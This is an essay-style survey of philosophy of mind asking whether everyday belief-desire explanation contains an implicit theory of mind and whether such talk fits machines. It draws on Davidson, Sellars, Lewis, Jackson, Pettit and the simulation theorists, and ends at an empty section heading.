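# Folk psychology and the intentional stance: whether everyday talk of beliefs and desires contains a theory of mind, and whether the theory fits machines

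## What do we say of someone when we say they wanted a beer?

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states, along with whatever assumptions the practice rests on. People use it without having to study it, on friends, strangers, politicians and pets, and now on machines. Since about the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers have argued over whether the practice contains a theory of the mind, whether such a theory could be wrong, and what it might fit besides human beings.

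A woman gets up from the sofa and walks to the fridge. Someone asks why, and a friend answers that she wanted a beer. Most people would accept this answer without asking for more. The friend has given a belief-desire explanation, which explains an action by what the agent (the one who acts) wanted and what the agent believed was a way to get it. But the friend mentioned only the desire.

The missing beliefs are that there is beer in the fridge and that walking over and opening the door will get her one. Without some such belief, wanting a beer would no more explain a walk to the fridge than a climb onto the roof. In *Action Explanation*, McGinn uses a similar case, a beer in the kitchen, to set out the orthodox view that the desire and the belief together produce the trip, and neither does so alone. The explanation also requires that no other desire override this one. Horgan and Woodward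 (1985), in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, include this condition in their general principle, which concerns a person who desires something, has no overriding desire, and believes that a certain kind of action will bring it about. If she badly wants to avoid her flatmate, and the flatmate is in the kitchen, she may not go.

Speakers leave all this out because it is usually pointless to mention both the belief and the desire, as Davidson (2001) observes in *Essays on Actions and Events*, which opens with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". A sailor who says he is easing the jib because he thinks that will stop the mainsail from backing does not need to add that he wants to stop it. In the beer example, the friend can leave out the belief because the hearer already knows where people keep beer. If she had walked to the piano stool instead, the friend would probably have added,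 "she thinks there's a beer in there."

If one of these states changes, the prediction changes too. If she believes that her flatmate drank the last bottle, she will stay where she is or go to the shop. If she believes the beer is on the balcony, she will go there instead of to the fridge, though her desire is the same. If her beliefs stay the same but she also wants to be sober for a drive home in an hour, she may go to the fridge and come back with lemonade.

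What is actually in the fridge doesn't affect whether she sets off. If the flatmate drank the last bottle and she doesn't know, she will walk to a fridge with no beer in it, and "because she wanted a beer" is still the right explanation. Davidson makes the same point with another example. If you step on his toes, that explains why he steps on yours only if he believes you did it, and his belief explains what he does whether it is true or false.

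### Content and direction of fit

The content of a belief or desire is what it is about, and a "that" clause gives it, as in "the belief that there is beer in the fridge." English tends to hide the contents of desires. In "She wanted a beer," the content is that she has the beer, or drinks it, since the bottle was already there. Davidson makes a similar point about a man who wants a gold watch in a shop window. This want explains why he went into the shop only because it suggests that he wanted to buy the watch. Davidson adds that such wants are general. Nobody who wants to turn on a light wants to do it at one exact moment with one exact movement of the finger, and any of an indefinite number of actions would do. Similarly, the bottle on the left would satisfy her as well as the one on the right.

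A belief and a desire can have the same content. A person expecting guests can believe that there is beer in the fridge, and can also want there to be beer in the fridge. So philosophers usually distinguish the two by direction of fit rather than content. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire moves a person to make the world match it.

The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him around town, writing down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the detective's list does not match the basket, he corrects the list, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the book. When the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" because he came home with margarine would not fix it. Belief is like the detective's list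 and desire is like the shopper's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, philosophers generally sort all states with contents of this kind into these two groups, and put suspecting, for example, with belief.

Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor of states that "aim" at things with a description of what the states do. He proposed that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not so. A desire for it to be so tends to survive the same perception, and it disposes the person to bring the thing about. When the woman at the fridge opens the door and sees no beer, her belief that there is beer in the fridge disappears at once, while her desire for one persists and leads her to go to the shop.

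Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that the proposal fails as a definition. If perceiving that there is no beer already involves believing that there is none, then Smith has used belief to define belief. If the perception is a mere appearance, it often leaves the contrary belief in place. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles ahead and still believes that the road is dry. Some desires also behave as the proposal says beliefs should. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but stops wanting it as the team starts losing. Sobel and Copp still accept that belief and desire answer to different standards, but they deny that direction of fit explains what the difference consists in. The shopping list can therefore still serve as an illustration.

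A more unusual dissent appears in *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay which holds that desires, like beliefs, can be correct or incorrect, because they represent the options before the agent as more or less valuable. On this view the woman's desire may simply get the value of a beer wrong, and it is her intention to fetch one that has the shopper's direction of fit. (The essay makes an exception for the automatic urge to move, which it counts as one component of desire.)

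None of these definitions mentions how it feels to want something. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, calls this the striking feature of the belief-desire picture, which identifies desire by how it combines with belief to produce action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that desiring tea is just being disposed to get oneself some, and that pleasant thoughts of tea are side effects. So we can say that someone wanted a beer without implying that she craved one.

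Saying that someone wanted a beer need not mean that they approved of drinking it either. Davidson uses the term "pro attitude" for all the states that can play the part of desire, including urges, tastes, moral principles and passing fancies. He says a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and finally give in to it without ever believing that it was worth doing.

### Having a reason and acting on it

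Suppose the woman wants a beer, believes there is one in the fridge, and walks to the fridge. She also wants to get away from the man talking to her on the sofa. Either desire, with a suitable belief, makes the walk sensible. But perhaps only the wish to escape got her up, and she would have stayed on the sofa, still wanting a beer, if the conversation had been better. In that case, her desire for a beer gave her a reason to go to the fridge, but it was not why she went.

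This is the central point of "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Davidson calls the pair of a pro attitude and a belief a primary reason. The attitude is towards actions with some property, such as getting her a beer, and the belief is that this action, under a certain description, has that property. The description matters because one action can have several. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside, all in a single action. Wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but gives no reason for alerting the prowler.

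A primary reason always justifies the action in a thin sense, since it shows something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. A reason the agent had but did not act on does this equally well. The sentence "he exercised and he wanted to reduce and thought exercise would do it" can be true of a man who exercised only to please his doctor. If he exercised in order to reduce, we can replace the first "and" with "because". Davidson proposes that "because" adds the claim that the desire and belief caused the action.

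Many philosophers at the time thought this could not be right. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of how the causal view lost and regained support, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites a cause of the kneeling. They held that reasons explain an action by letting an observer redescribe it and see its place in a pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm, and the movement makes sense once an observer learns that he is signalling a turn.

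Davidson accepts the redescription but denies that it is enough to explain the action. The driver may be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal, know how to signal, and raise his arm at that moment to wave to a friend. His reason to signal would fit the pattern, but it would not be why he raised his arm. Davidson's argument for causes therefore rests partly on the lack of a rival. He says that, without a satisfactory alternative, the best argument for such a scheme is that nothing else promises to explain the connection between reason and action.

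He then takes up the standard objections. One is that beliefs and desires are standing states, while causes are events. He replies that people often cite states as causes (a bridge collapses because of a structural defect) and that there is usually an event as well, such as the driver noticing his turn coming up.

A harder objection is that causes require laws. If a rock's hitting a window caused it to break, there should be some law behind the case, and nobody has a law for predicting when a person with a given desire will act on it. Davidson agrees that nobody has such a law, and thinks nobody will get one by refining the rough generalisations people already use. The consideration that afterwards looks like *the* reason was one of several the agent had at the time, and a predictive theory would have to weigh them all. But he denies that the law behind a causal claim must be in the same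 vocabulary as the claim. A hurricane can cause a catastrophe although there are no laws of nature about hurricanes or catastrophes. The laws behind the walk to the fridge may be neurological or chemical.

The causal view became dominant after 1963, though it has always had critics. McGinn objects that belief and desire are neither necessary nor sufficient for action. People hum, pull their earlobes and walk in their sleep, apparently with no belief about what this will achieve. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that action does need a desire, even if the agent never thinks about it. As for sufficiency, a person can want a beer, know where it is and stay put out of laziness. The right belief and desire can also cause a movement in the wrong way. If the thought of the last bottle agitates the woman so much that she jerks out of her seat and stumbles against the fridge, her desire and belief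 cause the movement, but she does not stumble for a reason. Davidson conceded in a footnote that his two conditions, that there is a primary reason and that it causes the action, are not sufficient together.

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, raises a different objection. He calls the argument unsound and finds no objective grounds for thinking that ordinary people regard beliefs as inner causes. He argues that recent experiments on how people explain behaviour fit better with Gilbert Ryle's older view. For Ryle, to say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that boasting is one of the things he does whenever he sees a chance of being admired. Similarly, "she wanted a beer" might be true and informative without naming anything that caused her to get up from the sofa.

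### Three questions

Whatever "because" means here, the friend who explained the walk relied on some connection between wanting, believing and doing. Horgan and Woodward could write part of it down, but most people could not, though they apply it dozens of times a day. Horgan and Woodward think the explanation rests on an implicit theory, a set of generalisations that people follow without being able to state them. They describe folk psychology as a network of principles that make up a sort of common-sense theory. But understanding one another might instead be a skill like riding a bicycle, which people do without a theory of balance.

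If everyday talk of beliefs and desires does contain a theory, that theory could still be false of people. An explanation can satisfy everyone who hears it and still cite things that do not exist. The friend's answer is useful because it lets others predict that she will look for a bottle opener next. Its usefulness may or may not settle whether anything in her is the desire for a beer, or the belief that there is one in the fridge.

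The remaining question is whether the theory could be true of something that is not human. Suppose a household robot rolls across the room, opens the fridge and brings a bottle to the sofa, and someone says that it went to the fridge because it wanted a beer. The sentence is the same as before, and it supports much the same predictions. If the robot's memory records that the beer is on the balcony, it goes to the balcony. If someone drinks the last bottle and the memory isn't updated, it goes to a fridge with no beer in it. An obvious objection is that the owner wanted the beer and the robot merely fetched it. Another is that the robot "wanted" the beer only as a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm.

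In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett starts from the idea that a thinking system does what it expects will achieve its goals. A thermostat can look like such a system. It "wants" the room at 68 degrees, "thinks" that closing a switch will achieve this, and closes the switch. But a single mechanism accounts for everything it does, closing the switch at 66 degrees and opening it at 70. Bennett holds that when one mechanical rule covers all of a system's behaviour, talk of its thoughts and wants is false and we should drop it.

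He expects people to react the same way to a chameleon if it turned out that one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained every catch. An animal is different if it gets its food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many different sights and smells. The only thing those episodes have in common is that each time the animal had evidence that some action would get it food, and took that action.

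On this test, a robot that runs along a rail to the fridge whenever someone presses a button is like a thermostat. A robot that tries the fridge, then the balcony, moves a chair out of its way and finally asks the neighbours is closer to the hunting animal. Bennett treats the difference as a matter of degree.

Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature could have beliefs and wants even if it had only one way of catching flies. Bennett answers that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, it intuitively has little claim to beliefs and wants, and that if many kinds of stimulus set off the movement, it passes his test anyway. He says the test depends on whether there is a single mechanism, known or not. By that standard, an engineer who can trace every motor command in the robot has not yet shown that it wanted nothing. To show that, she would have to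 find one rule, stated only in terms of what its sensors register and how its motors move, that covers the fridge, the balcony and the neighbours.

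## Does such an explanation contain a theory that nobody has stated?

A person who explains a walk to the fridge does not feel that she is applying a theory. In *What is Folk Psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1993) ask why the idea that she is applying one seems so plausible to philosophers and psychologists and so implausible to almost everyone else. They give a mostly historical answer, tracing the idea partly to the way cognitive scientists explain skills and partly to a piece of fiction that Wilfrid Sellars published in 1956.

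### Jones invents thoughts

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars imagines prehistoric people whose language describes only public things, such as objects in space and what people do and say. They can discuss what an utterance means, but they have no word for a thought. A genius called Jones notices that when people think out loud, their remarks help make sense of what they do next. If a woman mutters "there's beer in the fridge" and gets up, for example, others can understand why. Yet Jones also notices that people act just as intelligently when they have said nothing.

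Jones proposes that something goes on inside them in both cases. He models these inner episodes on speech and treats spoken remarks as the last step in a process that they begin. His neighbours learn to apply the theory to one another and then to themselves, at first by watching their own behaviour. Jones then trains a man called Dick to say "I am thinking that p" without watching his own behaviour, applauding when that behaviour supports the report and frowning when it doesn't. Dick becomes fairly reliable, and people begin to speak of each person's privileged access to his own thoughts.

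Nobody supposes that Jones existed. Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates the story as a conditional: if people with these resources learned this theory and went through this training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. If that is right, the actual history of our language doesn't matter much. Our talk of thoughts could be theoretical in the way that talk of molecules is, and a sincere report of one's own thoughts could be mistaken. This was what Sellars wanted, because his opponents held that such reports are certain. (Whether there could have been people like Jones's neighbours is itself open to argument, and Triplett and deVries, in *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?*, argue it out as a dialogue.)

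Stich and Ravenscroft raise the more awkward problem that Jones states his theory and teaches it, while we do neither. A neighbour who is asked for the principles of mind that she taught her children won't understand the question. If we had all learned an explicit theory, we would presumably discuss it now and then. So the story leaves us to explain how a theory could give words like "believes" and "wants" their meaning, and how people could have that theory without being able to state it.

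### From platitudes to definitions

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the meaning of words for mental states, starting with a story about a detective in a country house. The detective tells the guests that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X later met Z in the billiard room, and much more. He never explains who X, Y and Z are, but the guests understand the names because each one refers to whoever did the things the story attributes to it. If the guests then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all of it, and that no other three people did, it follows that X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard, without any further decision by the guests.

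Lewis suggests that we treat common-sense psychology as a theory that introduced its terms in the same way as the detective's story, though long before there were professional scientists. The theory consists of platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another. He includes only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The meanings of ordinary words are common knowledge, so they must come from platitudes that are common knowledge too.

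A full collection would be enormous, but three platitudes are enough to show the method:

1. Someone who faces an open fridge with beer in it tends to believe that there is beer in the fridge.
2. Someone who has gone for hours without a drink on a hot day tends to want a beer.
3. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge and wants a beer tends to go to the fridge.

Call the state of believing that there is beer in the fridge B, and the state of wanting a beer W. The theory then becomes a single sentence: facing the beer tends to cause B, hot hours without a drink tend to cause W, and B and W together tend to cause a walk to the fridge. Now replace B and W with variables and put "there are" in front:

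*There are states x and y such that facing the beer tends to cause x, hot hours without a drink tend to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause a walk to the fridge.*

Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey. If T[B, W] stands for the original theory, the Ramsey sentence is ∃x∃y T[x, y]. It leaves out "believes" and "wants" and keeps only words that people could understand without them. The remaining claim is that some pair of states plays these two parts. The sentence gives only the states' functional roles, meaning each state's pattern of causes and effects among inputs, behaviour and other states. It leaves open what the states consist of and how it feels to be in them.

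Lewis adds one more condition, that exactly one pair plays the parts. The definition is then

(B, W) = the one pair (x, y) such that T[x, y].

The third platitude gives the effect of the belief and the desire only in combination, so a definition of either one alone would be circular. Lewis's definition avoids this by defining both terms at once, just as the guests can work out who X and Y are at the same time.

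The first two platitudes are needed to tell the belief and the desire apart, because x and y could swap places in the third and it would still be true. If the third were the whole theory, two assignments would fit it equally well. Lewis would then conclude that "B" and "W" name nothing, because each term is supposed to name the only occupant of its role, and each role would have two. A longer theory could add Michael Smith's point that seeing an empty fridge gets rid of x but not y.

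Three platitudes are also far too few. Apart from the word "drink", a robot with two switches could fit the theory. A camera closes one switch when there is beer in front of it, a timer and a thermometer close the other after several hot hours, and the robot rolls to the fridge when both are closed. Few people would say that it wants a beer, and Lewis needn't say so either, because he told us to collect *all* the platitudes. Once the list includes what she does if she thinks the beer is on the balcony, or if she is avoiding her flatmate, the robot no longer fits the theory.

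With a complete list, physiologists could help settle what a belief is. By definition, mental state M is whatever occupies causal role R. If physiologists find that neural state N occupies R, it follows logically that M is N, so nobody has to adopt that identity for the sake of a simpler science. Lewis allows that a different neural state, or a non-neural one, might occupy the same role in a different organism. He also allows for errors in the theory. If the detective should have put Y in the attic at 11:37, his story is strictly true of nobody, but it is *nearly* true of three people, so the names should still refer to them. Lewis admits that near truth is hard to analyse, though easy to understand.

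The method works on any theory that introduces new terms, so someone still has to choose the theory. Commonsense functionalism is the view that the everyday one supplies the definitions. To have a belief or desire is to be in a state that fills its folk role, which is Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's name for the functional role that everyday practice assigns to it. Psychofunctionalism is the view that the defining roles are those that a future scientific psychology will discover. (According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, his theory of thinking was already "proto-functionalist".)

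The choice affects which systems count as believers. Suppose psychologists discover that human beliefs fade at a characteristic rate unless something refreshes them. A psychofunctionalist could make this part of what a belief is, and a creature whose memory never faded would then have no beliefs, however well it fitted the platitudes. A commonsense functionalist would count it as a believer. Commonsense functionalism also excludes some things. Jackson and Pettit (1990) remark in *In defence of folk psychology* that the Taj Mahal has no beliefs or desires because it does not satisfy the theory.

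### The racing driver

Lewis's platitudes are things that people will readily agree to, but people probably rely on more than these when they predict one another. Jackson and Pettit think we rely on much more, and that we know it implicitly.

Their argument starts from our success in predicting behaviour. We see how someone behaves in certain circumstances, attribute some beliefs and desires to her, and use those to predict what she will do in other circumstances. These predictions come true much too often for this to be chance. Stich and Ravenscroft give the example of a motorist approaching a red light. Almost everyone will predict that she will stop, and she nearly always does. If we reliably get from behaviour to mental states and on to correct predictions, we must have grasped some connection between them, whether or not we can put it into words.

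Jackson and Pettit compare us with a racing driver. The fastest safe speed through a bend depends on how tight the bend is, how the road slopes, and the state of the surface and the tyres. A good driver may be unable to write down how these factors combine. But someone who gets the speed right on bend after bend, including bends she has never driven before, does so by more than luck. Her speed varies with those factors in roughly the way it should, and in that sense she knows how they are related.

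The comparison helps with an objection from Stephen Schiffer, who points out that ordinary people cannot complete the generalisations that make up their supposed theory. If a woman wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge, she will go to the fridge, unless she is asleep, has promised not to drink, or would have to climb over the dog. Nobody can finish the list of exceptions, and adding "other things being equal" allows for the rest without saying what they are. If nobody knows the completed generalisation, it is hard to see how it could be part of a theory that everybody holds.

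Jackson and Pettit reply that people can know a generalisation without being able to state it. The driver can't complete her formula either. We can still deal with exceptions as they turn up. Someone who hears that the flatmate is in the kitchen will change her prediction at once, even though she never had "unless she is avoiding someone in the kitchen" on a list.

This seems right, but a sceptic can accept all of it and still deny that there is a theory. A cyclist's adjustments also vary appropriately with speed and lean, and the sceptic sees no need to credit the cyclist with a theory. *Presumptuous Naturalism* objects that the programme Lewis began and Jackson extended simply presumes that everyday practices involve implicit theories. Defenders of the programme need to identify a relevant difference between understanding people and riding a bicycle.

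Jackson uses grammar as his model of an unstated theory in an exchange of letters from 2005, which Jackson, Mason and Stich published in *Folk Psychology and Tacit Theories*. English speakers can sort acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Getting from this sorting to a grammar book took hard work but no brain science. The work put into words a pattern that speakers already recognised. He contrasts this with hearing where a sound comes from, which the brain does partly by using differences in phase between the two ears, although the hearer has no beliefs about phase.

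He also contrasts it with chicken sexing, in which, as philosophers tell the story, an expert sorts male chicks from female ones but can't say how they differ. A speaker who rejects "She are happy", by contrast, knows what is wrong with it and how to fix it. A child who has never heard a definition of a circle can point to the bump that spoils a drawing of one. Likewise, if the woman in the beer example stays on the sofa when everyone expected her to get up, people can suggest why. She may think the beer has gone, or she may have spotted the flatmate. Cyclists usually can't explain a wobble in this way.

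Stich and Kelby Mason are not convinced. They say they would have no idea how to mend "The the the in loud a a". More seriously, they can't see what "pattern" speakers are supposed to know. If it is just the set of acceptable sentences, then to say that someone implicitly knows the pattern is to say that she would sort sentences correctly, which describes her ability without explaining it. The same worry applies to the argument from successful prediction. Jackson and Pettit infer knowledge from success, but the knowledge can explain the success only if it is something more than the success.

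### Three ways of believing something

Pettit later described a kind of belief that could be the something more. *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (Pettit 1998) starts from a puzzle about philosophy. Philosophers say they are spelling out what people already believe. What they spell out has to be familiar enough for people to recognise it as theirs, since otherwise the philosophers are adding something new, but unfamiliar enough for people to learn from it. Pettit thinks the two usual ideas of belief each make one of these impossible.

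On the behavioural idea, to believe that p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if p were true. This definition counts far too many things as beliefs. A mathematical theorem is true however things turn out, so whatever you do is suited to a world in which it is true. On this definition, then, everyone already believes every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. A philosopher who claimed that people had believed such a theorem all along could not check the claim against anything those people understood.

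Judgmental belief requires a person both to act as if p and to be disposed to assent to "p", or to a sentence that means the same. This definition is too narrow, because a philosopher who spells out what someone believes in this sense has to produce a sentence with the same meaning as one the person already accepts. That teaches the person nothing except perhaps some vocabulary.

Pettit's third kind is practical belief. The person acts as if p and is disposed to reason on a p-pattern. In case after case, she treats certain considerations as reasons for a conclusion, and they would be reasons for it if p were true. She doesn't need words for p itself.

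His main example is modus ponens, the principle that if p is true, and q is true if p is, then q is true. Suppose a man who has never studied logic accepts that if the shop is shut there will be no beer, and that the shop is shut. He concludes that there will be no beer, and he objects when someone else accepts both premises but expects beer anyway. He reasons the same way about trains and football results, without noticing that the inferences have anything in common. When a logic teacher states the principle, he recognises it as one he has always followed. He also learns something, because he now sees in general form what he had accepted only case by case.

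Another example is closer to "believes" and "wants", since it concerns what a word means. When a thing doesn't look red, people give that as a reason for saying it isn't red. They withdraw the argument if the lighting is so strange that even ripe tomatoes don't look red in it, and they discount the opinion of someone who is colour-blind. They reason as though a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, even though they may not have the concept of a normal observer.

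Pettit uses Lewis Carroll's fable of Achilles and the Tortoise to show that nobody could turn every practical belief into a judgmental one. The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but won't accept the conclusion Z until Achilles adds a further premise, that if A and B are true then Z is true. Achilles adds it, and the Tortoise asks for another premise linking all three to Z, and so on without end. At some point a person has to move from premises to a conclusion without first assenting to a principle that permits the move.

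Pettit then applies the idea to folk psychology. He holds that the principles connecting belief, desire and action are, at least in good part, practical beliefs, and that together they form a "lived theory". Suppose the woman goes to the piano stool, and a guest who knows she wants a beer says "she must think there's one in there." When somebody mentions that she put the sheet music in the stool that morning and saw no beer, the guest drops that explanation and looks for a different desire. He counts as reasons exactly the things that would be reasons if people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. If he read that principle in a philosophy book, he would probably find it obvious, and he would be agreeing to something he already followed.

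This also answers the complaint about Jones. Nobody has to have stated or taught the theory, and there needn't have been a time when people spoke only of stimuli and movements, before they began to speculate about what lay behind them. In Lewis's method, the theorist explains the new terms in words that everyone already understands. Pettit says that at least some of the principles might exist only in how people reason with the new terms.

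Practical belief requires more than successful prediction. Stich and Ravenscroft mention a family cat that is very good at anticipating which way a mouse will run. The cat succeeds too often for chance, so if success alone were enough, we might credit it with a theory of mice. It would not have a practical belief in Pettit's sense, because that requires reasoning, which for him means looking for considerations that bear on a question and wanting one's beliefs to respond to them. A system whose beliefs fit together merely because it was designed well does not reason either. People's practice of giving and withdrawing reasons for their predictions therefore supports the claim that they have an implicit theory of mind more than their success at prediction does.

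The guest's remarks about the piano stool still don't settle which principle lies behind them. They fit the principle that people do what they believe will get them what they want, but they also fit the principle that people do this except on Tuesdays in a leap year. Pettit acknowledges problems about what fixes the exact content of a practical belief, but gives them no special weight because the same problems arise for the other kinds of belief. That is a fair reason not to single out practical beliefs, but it doesn't solve the problems.

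### In the head or on paper

Stich and Ravenscroft think that arguments about folk psychology go wrong because people use the term for very different things. On what they call an external account, folk psychology is the collection of platitudes that people will agree to, or a neater theory from which those platitudes follow. Folk psychology in this sense could exist entirely on paper. On an internal account, it is whatever is stored in people's heads and produces their explanations and predictions.

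The internal account comes from cognitive science. Stich and Ravenscroft borrow a picture from Jerry Fodor, who imagined a little man in the head with a library. When you want to tie your shoes, he takes down *Tying One's Shoes*, reads out the steps and presses the buttons that carry them out. A serious theory replaces the man with simpler and simpler mechanisms, but it may keep the book, as stored information that the person can't consciously access. People could be using similar information when they explain why someone walked to the fridge.

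Such an explanation is unlikely to contain just the platitudes. People agree to so many of them that the brain can hardly store each one separately. The platitudes are probably also incomplete, since a full account of how we predict behaviour would need principles that nobody recognises, as linguists' accounts of grammar do.

The book might contain a recipe rather than a theory. A recipe can work well or badly, but it can't be true or false because it contains no claims. If the brain understands other people by following a recipe, or by using a network whose contents nobody can translate into sentences, then folk psychology on the internal account can't be a false theory. An external folk psychology can be false, because it consists of claims. But it may have nothing to do with how people actually arrive at their predictions, and there may be several equally simple ways to draw it up.

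In his letters to Mason and Stich, Jackson identifies a theory with its content, which is how things would have to be for the theory to be true. He doesn't think of folk psychology as something in the head, but he doesn't quite accept the external accounts either. The content of the Big Bang theory, for example, isn't in anyone's head, although a cosmologist holds the theory because of facts about her head. On this view, someone who describes what is stored in the brain and someone who writes out the platitudes aren't offering rival accounts, because the first is explaining how people hold folk psychology and the second is proposing what its content is.

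Mason and Stich question how Jackson would find the content of an unstated theory. They argue that if one grammar fits all of a speaker's judgements, indefinitely many others do too. Linguists who want the one she really uses have to look beyond her judgements to evidence such as reaction times and how children learn. Jackson replies by comparing grammar to a circle, which can be defined by its distance from a central point or as the shape that encloses the most area for its perimeter. Both definitions describe the same shape, and he thinks the same is true of grammars that fit all the same judgements.

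The answer works for circles because anyone can prove that the definitions pick out the same figures. It works less well for folk psychology. Two theories could agree about every person anyone has had to explain and still disagree about a robot that fetches beer from the balcony, because the everyday cases that both fit did not include robots. If people's judgements about one another don't settle the robot's case, then working out what folk psychology implies about it may mean choosing between theories, rather than identifying something everybody is already committed to.

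On the internal account, psychologists have to find out whether there is a theory at all. Some of them think we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place and seeing what we would decide. Stich and Ravenscroft doubt this, but they point out that even if it were true, people would still agree with the platitudes. Someone could still collect the platitudes into a theory and ask whether that theory is true, even if nobody had ever used it to understand anyone.

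## Could we understand one another without a theory?

If you ask a man what his sister would do if she found the fridge empty, he will probably picture the empty fridge and notice what he would do next, without consulting any principles about belief and desire. In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed that people understand one another largely in this way, and Alvin Goldman took up the idea a few years later. If they are right, people can predict each other well without even an implicit theory of mind.

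### Using your own mind as a model

Suppose the man on the sofa wants to predict what the woman beside him will do. He pretends to want a beer and to believe there is one in the fridge, as she does. His own decision-making then works on these pretended states as it would on real ones, except that he doesn't act on the result. He reaches a decision to go to the fridge, so he predicts that she will go. He needs no generalisation about how beliefs and desires lead to action, because his own mind already works in the way such a generalisation would describe. Similarly, engineers can test a model wing in a wind tunnel to find out how the real wing will behave without solving the equations, provided the model is similar enough.

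This gives the simulationist an easy answer to Schiffer's complaint that nobody can finish the list of exceptions. The man doesn't need a list, because he can imagine having to climb over the dog and find that he would rather stay where he is.

The three philosophers disagree about the details. Goldman thinks the man recognises his own pretended decision by introspection and infers that she will make the same one, so he must already have the concept of a decision. Gordon denies that the man infers her decision from his own. He thinks the man imagines being her and, within the pretence, considers only what to do. Heal makes a narrower claim about how one thought leads to another. To work out what someone will conclude from premises about beer, you have to think about beer and rely on your own sense of what follows. Heal doesn't claim that this would tell you how drinking six beers affects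 a person's judgement.

Goldman borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, while Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Nearly everyone says that Tees will be more upset. Goldman thought it unlikely that all the people who said this had a principle about such cases, and more likely that they imagined being each man.

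Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols replied with cases in which people wrongly predict what others will do. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket later wanted several times as much money for it as people who had simply been given one. Most people who hear about the experiment don't expect this. If they were running the case through their own decision-making, they should have predicted the higher price. Someone who relies on a theory, however, will make wrong predictions wherever the theory is wrong. Simulationists answer that imagining choosing a ticket isn't the same input as choosing one. That is a fair reply, but it makes simulation hard to test, since its defenders can blame any wrong prediction on the input.

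Another version of simulation applies to bodily movements, and holds that people anticipate a reach by using the motor system that would produce it. Melzel, Altvater-Mackensen and Ganglmayer (2025) tested this by showing people a hand that moved slightly differently depending on whether it was reaching for a near or a far object. Adults used the movement to look ahead to the right object, but children aged three to ten did not. Ten-year-olds can explain people's actions well, so they probably don't rely on this sort of simulation to do it.

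### Making people predictable

Jackson and Pettit's argument from successful prediction may give too much credit to the people making the predictions. The motorist at the red light was taught to stop there, and the police fine people who don't. An observer who knows only that cars stop at red lights can predict just as well that she will stop. Curry quotes the psychologist Ian Apperly, who similarly holds that everyday life is regular enough for people to get by mostly on scripts, roles and habits, and that they reason explicitly about one another's beliefs only now and then.

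Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki extend the point to belief-desire explanation. McGeer thinks that people also regulate one another when they attribute beliefs and desires. If a child says she wants the red cup and then pushes it away, her father will remind her that she asked for it. A man who says he believes the shop is shut, and then sets off for it, will be expected to explain himself. People learn to behave as their declared beliefs and desires would lead others to expect, so attributions come true partly because people try to live up to them. Zawidzki calls the wider process mindshaping, which includes imitation, teaching and the punishment of people who break norms. He thinks these practices make the members of a group similar enough that attributing beliefs to them is practical.

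This could explain much of our success, but we would still need to grasp how belief and action are connected. Anyone who objects to the man's walk has to see that it doesn't fit his belief about the shop. McGeer can say that they see this the way a chess player sees an illegal move, by knowing the game rather than by having a theory of chess players. Pettit could reply that knowing the game in this way, and giving reasons accordingly, is close to what he means by a practical belief.

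Daniel Hutto, who wrote *Presumptuous Naturalism*, suggests that children learn to explain by reasons from stories. Adults tell them stories and stop to discuss why the characters act as they do, asking, for example, why Little Red Riding Hood went up to the bed and who she thought was in it. A child learns from many such stories how a belief and a desire fit together, and what can interfere, such as a promise or a bad mood. Hutto sees no need to suppose that the child extracts principles from these examples.

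Curry cites studies in which talking with parents about how actions depend on beliefs affected how soon children understood false beliefs, while talking about physical causes did not speed this up. But a theorist can say these conversations give children evidence for their theory, and a simulationist can say they give children practice in imagining other points of view.

A child who knew nothing about reasons could hardly follow the story. But Hutto can accept that children have some understanding of reasons beforehand, and two-year-olds do seem to have some. In *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning*, Steglich-Petersen and Michael describe a 1990 experiment by Henry Wellman and Jacqueline Woolley with children of that age. When a character in a story wanted something different from what the child wanted, 85% of the children answered correctly on all three trials,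 but only 45% did when the character had a different belief about where something was.

### Where will Maxi look?

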